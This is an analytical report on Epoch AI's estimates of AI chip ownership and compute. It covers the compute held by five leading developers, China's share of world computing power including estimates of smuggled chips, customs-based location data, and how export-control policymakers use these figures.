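Epoch assigns each chip to the company that controls it, without applying strict legal criteria, and assigns rented chips to the cloud company. At the Abilene campus, Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site, but Oracle buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI, so Epoch counts them as Oracle's. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so they barely appear in the ownership data.

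In September 2026 Epoch AI published separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
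| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a slightly higher median estimate for SpaceXAI, 635,000, because its model includes a one-in-three chance that part of the next phase of Colossus 2 was already running.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this capacity into a number of chips much as it does for CoreWeave. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the main estimate.

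Anthropic's capacity figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had an interest in understating it, but Anthropic's spending suggests an even lower figure. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent, while the memo puts its capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, or that it pays less for its capacity because it uses many Trainium chips and TPUs. The Amazon sites in Indiana and Mississippi gave it an estimated 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips, which makes a total above 1 million H100e plausible.

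Press reports had indicated that Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, close to the $8.9 billion given in the company's later filing for its stock market listing, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

The size of OpenAI's lead over Anthropic also depends on whether to count the compute used when cloud companies sell access to the two developers' models on their own platforms. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but probably not for OpenAI, which did not pay for it. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

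### Why Google DeepMind's range is so wide

The upper end of DeepMind's interval is two and a half times the lower end, mainly because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips. Epoch estimates about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Alphabet's finance chief said roughly half of the company's machine learning compute went to Google Cloud that year. But Google Cloud's half includes chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and the other half includes chips for advertising, search and other products.

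Epoch assumes that DeepMind accounted for 20 to 60% of the cloud half and 40 to 80% of the internal half. The central values are 35% and 57%, which give DeepMind 46% of the running chips:

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

Epoch acknowledges that these shares involve "significant guesswork". SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. Epoch finds this hard to reconcile with the even split between cloud and internal use, because training and Gemini's consumer products together would leave little compute for Google's other internal needs.

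Meta's lab poses the same problem. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements on its social networks, and Epoch assumes that the lab gets between 33% and 80% of the company's chips. So although Google and Meta own far more chips than OpenAI controls, it is unclear whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, and Meta's lab probably had less.

### How much of the world's compute the five developers use

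The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, roughly 30% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. This total is a simple sum, not an Epoch estimate.

The five developers used a higher share of the chips that were running, about 38% if that number was about 16 million H100e. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, which Epoch AI published in May 2026, also concluded that they probably had less than half. If installation took six months instead of three, only about 12 million H100e would have been running, and the developers' 6.1 million would be about half. The totals for DeepMind and Meta's lab would also shrink, because Epoch derives them from the number of running chips.

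The article suggests that the remaining compute went to smaller developers, openly available models, recommendation systems and AI for images, video, biology and robotics. According to the article, the leading developers' share is likely to grow. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute, and theirs quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years.

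### Ownership is becoming harder to assign

Some data centers have several owners. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, which Epoch assigns entirely to xAI, and Meta's planned Hyperion data center will also have joint owners.

Anthropic has begun to buy its own chips. It ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI interprets Broadcom's remarks as a plan to deliver 1 gigawatt in 2026. That would be about 600,000 chips, or roughly 1.4 million H100e, which is more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Epoch can therefore no longer assign every TPU to Google. In September 2026, according to CRN, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves becoming hyperscalers.

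SpaceX, which acquired xAI, now rents AI chips to other developers. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million of these remained for SpaceXAI. Google, the largest owner of AI chips, agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026.

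## How much is in China and the United States, and how policymakers use the figures

Epoch AI's ownership data from April 2026 put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just above 5% at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch's later estimate of smuggled chips raises the share to about 9%, and a dataset from October 2026, built mainly from customs records, gives about 10%. Most of this increase comes from new evidence and different definitions, not from new chips arriving in China.

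### Chips that China bought officially or made itself

The April figure has two main parts. Chinese customers had bought about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips through official channels since 2022, and Huawei had supplied about 710,000 H100e of its Ascend chips. Together they make up 1.11 million H100e, or 5.6% of the 20 million sold worldwide.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker models for Chinese customers, first the A800 and H800 and later the H20. Nvidia never published separate revenue for the A800 and H800, so Epoch AI inferred the number of each from Nvidia's total sales to China at the time. Epoch AI also assumes that Chinese customers bought 10 to 20% of all A100s before the restrictions began.

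China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the US government began requiring a license for them in April 2025. Because the H20 has a low rated speed, these chips amounted to only about 220,000 H100e. That is about $80,000 per H100e, roughly three times the price of an H100, though rated speed understates the H20's value for inference.

For Huawei, Epoch combines analysts' estimates and press reports about shipments. It assigns all Ascend chips to China because customers in most other countries can buy better American chips, and the US government has warned that using Ascends could bring penalties. Epoch also assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made, which it acknowledges may be wrong. By these estimates, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power in the year to April 2026, at least by rated speed.

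Other estimates of Huawei's output are lower. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, according to Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, as a B200 does, that is 150,000 to 400,000 H100e. Epoch's estimate for 2024 and 2025 already averages about 355,000 H100e a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 even if it made 800,000 chips, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch's estimate for Huawei is about 6% of its estimate for Nvidia over 2024 and 2025 combined.

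These sources may convert Huawei's chips differently, so part of the gap could come from the units. Still, Epoch's Huawei figure looks more likely to be too high than too low. If it were half as large, the April share would fall below 4%.

The April figure also leaves out some Chinese chips. Epoch AI now tracks sales by Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, but its April ownership method did not cover them. AMD's official sales to China matter less, at $390 million in 2025, or about 32,500 chips.

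### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into mainland China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses indictments and investigative journalism to estimate the trade in two ways, from chips leaving legitimate supply chains (diversion) and from chips on sale inside China (resale).

Epoch AI compiled public allegations of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of this. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e, to a company that was sending it on to China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, and the missing 50,000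 would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100e.

How much reached China is very uncertain in both cases. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of servers did, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. Megaspeed's missing chips may have gone elsewhere. Epoch therefore allows for $1.25 to $2.5 billion from Supermicro and for as little as zero from Megaspeed.

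The researchers then scaled up the total to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about 25% of smuggling had been detected, based partly on detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. This is the weakest step in the calculation, because the total would be ten times the known number of chips at a detection rate of 10%, but only 1.25 times at 80%. (The study's main text gives a range of 10 to 80%, but one of its notes gives 10 to 60%.) They estimated that 530,000 H100e had been diverted, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

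For the resale estimate, the researchers multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sold. Journalists had found 70 to 100 vendors in 2024, and the researchers used ranges of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. They assumed that a vendor normally sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, but allowed for much larger volumes between April and July 2025, when H20 exports had stopped and one vendor reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware. They also allowed for buyers who smuggled chips without using a vendor. This gave an estimate of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

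Epoch averaged the two results in each run of its Monte Carlo model, giving diversion more weight. Averaging narrows the interval because the two results are rarely both extreme in the same run. But both results estimate the same quantity, and their errors may not cancel out. If each run had used only one result, the interval would have been roughly 200,000 to 2 million, so the published range probably understates the uncertainty.

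Two earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covered 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk added a figure for 2025.

| Period | Earlier estimate (H100e) | Epoch AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |
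| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

The estimates are closer when measured in chips. For 2024, CNAS estimated about 140,000 and Epoch 169,000. Epoch assumed a more powerful mix, with about 83% of the 2024 chips from the Hopper generation, compared with 67% for CNAS, and about half of the 2025 chips from the Blackwell generation. The Supermicro indictment supports the Blackwell assumption, since it describes shipments of those chips from April 2025.

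The similar results only weakly confirm one another, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modeled its resale estimate on the CNAS method.

Adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips to the 1.11 million H100e from official sales and Huawei gives China 1.77 million H100e, or about 9% of the world total. Using the low and high ends of the smuggling range gives about 7% and 14%. These shares are a simple calculation, not an Epoch estimate, and they treat the other numbers as exact. The world total stays at 20 million because Nvidia's revenue already includes the smuggled chips. Counting them in China mostly moves them out of the "Other" owner category.

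New evidence could still change the estimate. Epoch published its estimate months before the Foreign Policy Research Institute published *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026). *The Ring of Global Compute* discusses a scandal around Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive, and Nvidia's interest in the Chinese market.

### What customs records add

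In September 2026, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could produce this gap because exporters have a reason to hide the shipments, but selling the chips inside China is legal.

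At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would correspond to about 180,000 H100e. At black-market prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times higher, it would correspond to 90,000 to 120,000. Both figures are well within Epoch's estimate for all routes. But the calculation assumes that all the unexplained servers contained restricted chips, and two countries' trade records can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. The gap can't simply be added to the 660,000, because Megaspeed's data centers are in Malaysia and some chips may be counted in both.

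C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found signs of diverted chips in government records and trade data. C4ADS thinks its count is almost certainly too low, because it covers six months and includes only chips the documents explicitly mention.

Epoch AI used trade data much more broadly in *AI Chip Imports*, which it launched on October 27, 2026. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records can show where the chips go next. Epoch adds the chips that countries make for themselves. According to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

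The American share is rising. The United States accounted for 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the dataset. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but a smaller share of the computing power, so its average chip was only about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

It is unclear whether the 10% includes smuggled chips, because Epoch mentions Chinese-made chips in its summary but not smuggled ones. In principle, customs data would capture a server that a Chinese importer declared on arrival, even if the exporter had hidden it. A server that nobody declared would still be counted in the last country that recorded it. The 10% is close to the 9% that includes smuggling, but this doesn't show that the 10% includes it too, because the customs figure covers a longer period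 and may include Chinese chips that the April ownership data left out.

The 10% estimate for China is lower than its share in the 2025 supercomputer dataset, but that sample was too small to show that China's share has fallen.

### Location, ownership and use

American companies own a larger share of the world's computing power than is located in the United States. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together owned at least 78% of the total at the end of 2025, and some of their data centers are abroad. The customs-based estimate of 72% covers only chips in the United States, whoever owns them.

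The main complication in measuring how much China has is that Chinese companies also rent computing power. Oracle, for example, rents it to Chinese customers, reportedly from data centers outside China. If one of those data centers is in Malaysia, its chips count as Malaysian by location and American by ownership, even though a Chinese company uses them.

| Measure | China's share | Period |
|---|---|---|
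| Ownership, without smuggled chips | just above 5% | end of 2025 |
| Ownership, with smuggled chips | about 9% (7 to 14%) | end of 2025 |
| Location | about 10% | 2022 to 2026 |
| Use, including chips rented abroad | no Epoch estimate | |

Rented capacity may add substantially to the computing power available to China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put Chinese access to foreign cloud computing at 1 million H100e in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is almost as large as the 1.11 million H100e that China had from official purchases and Huawei at the end of 2025. ServerNews is a trade publication relaying another outlet's report, so its figures are only a rough indication of scale.

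Renting chips abroad was generally legal for Chinese companies until late 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was studying the practice in August, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia imposed its own limits in early November, including a 51% quota for non-Chinese business at its cloud partners.

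A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Epoch's datasets on chip owners and imports cannot show whether the rule works. If a Chinese company lost access to chips in Malaysia and an Indian company rented them instead, neither dataset would change.

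*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. The US government had licensed some H200 exports, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At one H100e per chip, the stockpile has more computing power than all the Nvidia chips China had officially bought by the end of 2025. Whether it belongs in China's total depends on whether the count includes Hong Kong and chips not yet in use.

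### How policymakers use the figures

The clearest documented use of Epoch's data by a government institution is a Federal Reserve (2026) staff note from February. It charts the computing power of known AI clusters through July 2025 and planned expansion through 2030. The note draws on Epoch's list of individual clusters, which began as the 2025 supercomputer dataset, and does not use the later estimates of chip sales or ownership.

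Federal Reserve staff describe the Chinese data as lower-bound estimates and leave China out of the chart of planned clusters because too little information is available. Treating China's total as a lower bound is sensible, but its share isn't necessarily one, because the list also misses many American clusters. The true gap between the countries could be larger or smaller than the chart suggests.

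Epoch's data can also help with licensing decisions. Under US policy, exporters of H200s to China must show that the sales will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. The rule includes no test for this, so the Institute for Progress proposed one. Its method distinguishes between selling China existing chips that American customers would otherwise buy and using factory capacity that could have made comparable or better chips for those customers. The institute found only weak public evidence that exporting existing H200s at current prices would divert chips that American customers would otherwise buy.

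Epoch's *AI Chip Components* dataset can help answer the question about factory capacity. It tracks the advanced processor silicon, memory and packaging that leading chip designers use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the components in each one. A million H200s, for example, need 141 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Analysts can compare this amount with the world's supply, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* lists assessing the H200 licensing condition among the dataset's uses.

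Such a comparison can show how much of a scarce component an export order would use, but not whether an American company would have bought the chips made with that component, or how many finished H200s are in warehouses.

Smuggling estimates have entered the debate about whether to track chips after sale. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 without naming its source. This could be Epoch's median of 466,000 chips or Zakaria's 452,000, which is measured in H100e and corresponds to only 378,000 chips. Either way, the single number leaves out the uncertainty. Epoch's interval for the number of chips runs from 211,000 to more than a million.

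Epoch's figures are most useful in export policy for questions of scale. Even if smuggling was at the top of Epoch's range, American companies owned more than five times as much computing power as China did at the end of 2025. Chinese production is unlikely to close the gap soon, since Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Policymakers can also use the figures to compare a proposed sale with what China already has. Releasing the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add about a third to the 1.77 million H100e that China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

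Epoch's estimates are much less useful for judging enforcement. The upper end of its interval for smuggling in 2025 alone is almost seven times the lower end, so the estimates might not show a crackdown that cut the trade in half. H100e is also an imperfect measure of what a chip would let China do. By that measure, a B200 counts as 2.5 H200s, but the Institute for Progress separately estimated that Blackwell chips had little advantage over H200s for many inference tasks, up to a fivefold advantage for others, and a 1.5-fold advantage for training clusters.

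Policymakers also cannot use the data to verify what a particular Chinese company holds. Epoch assigns both Huawei's chips and official Nvidia sales to Chinese customers as a group, and its smuggling estimate does not identify the final users. Epoch can sometimes estimate the computing capacity of a single site. In November 2026, it estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. But an estimate for one site does not show what else a company owns or rents. To find a specific company's chips, regulators would need sales records, inspections or the location verification methods that Tavenner discusses, which help determine where individual chips are.
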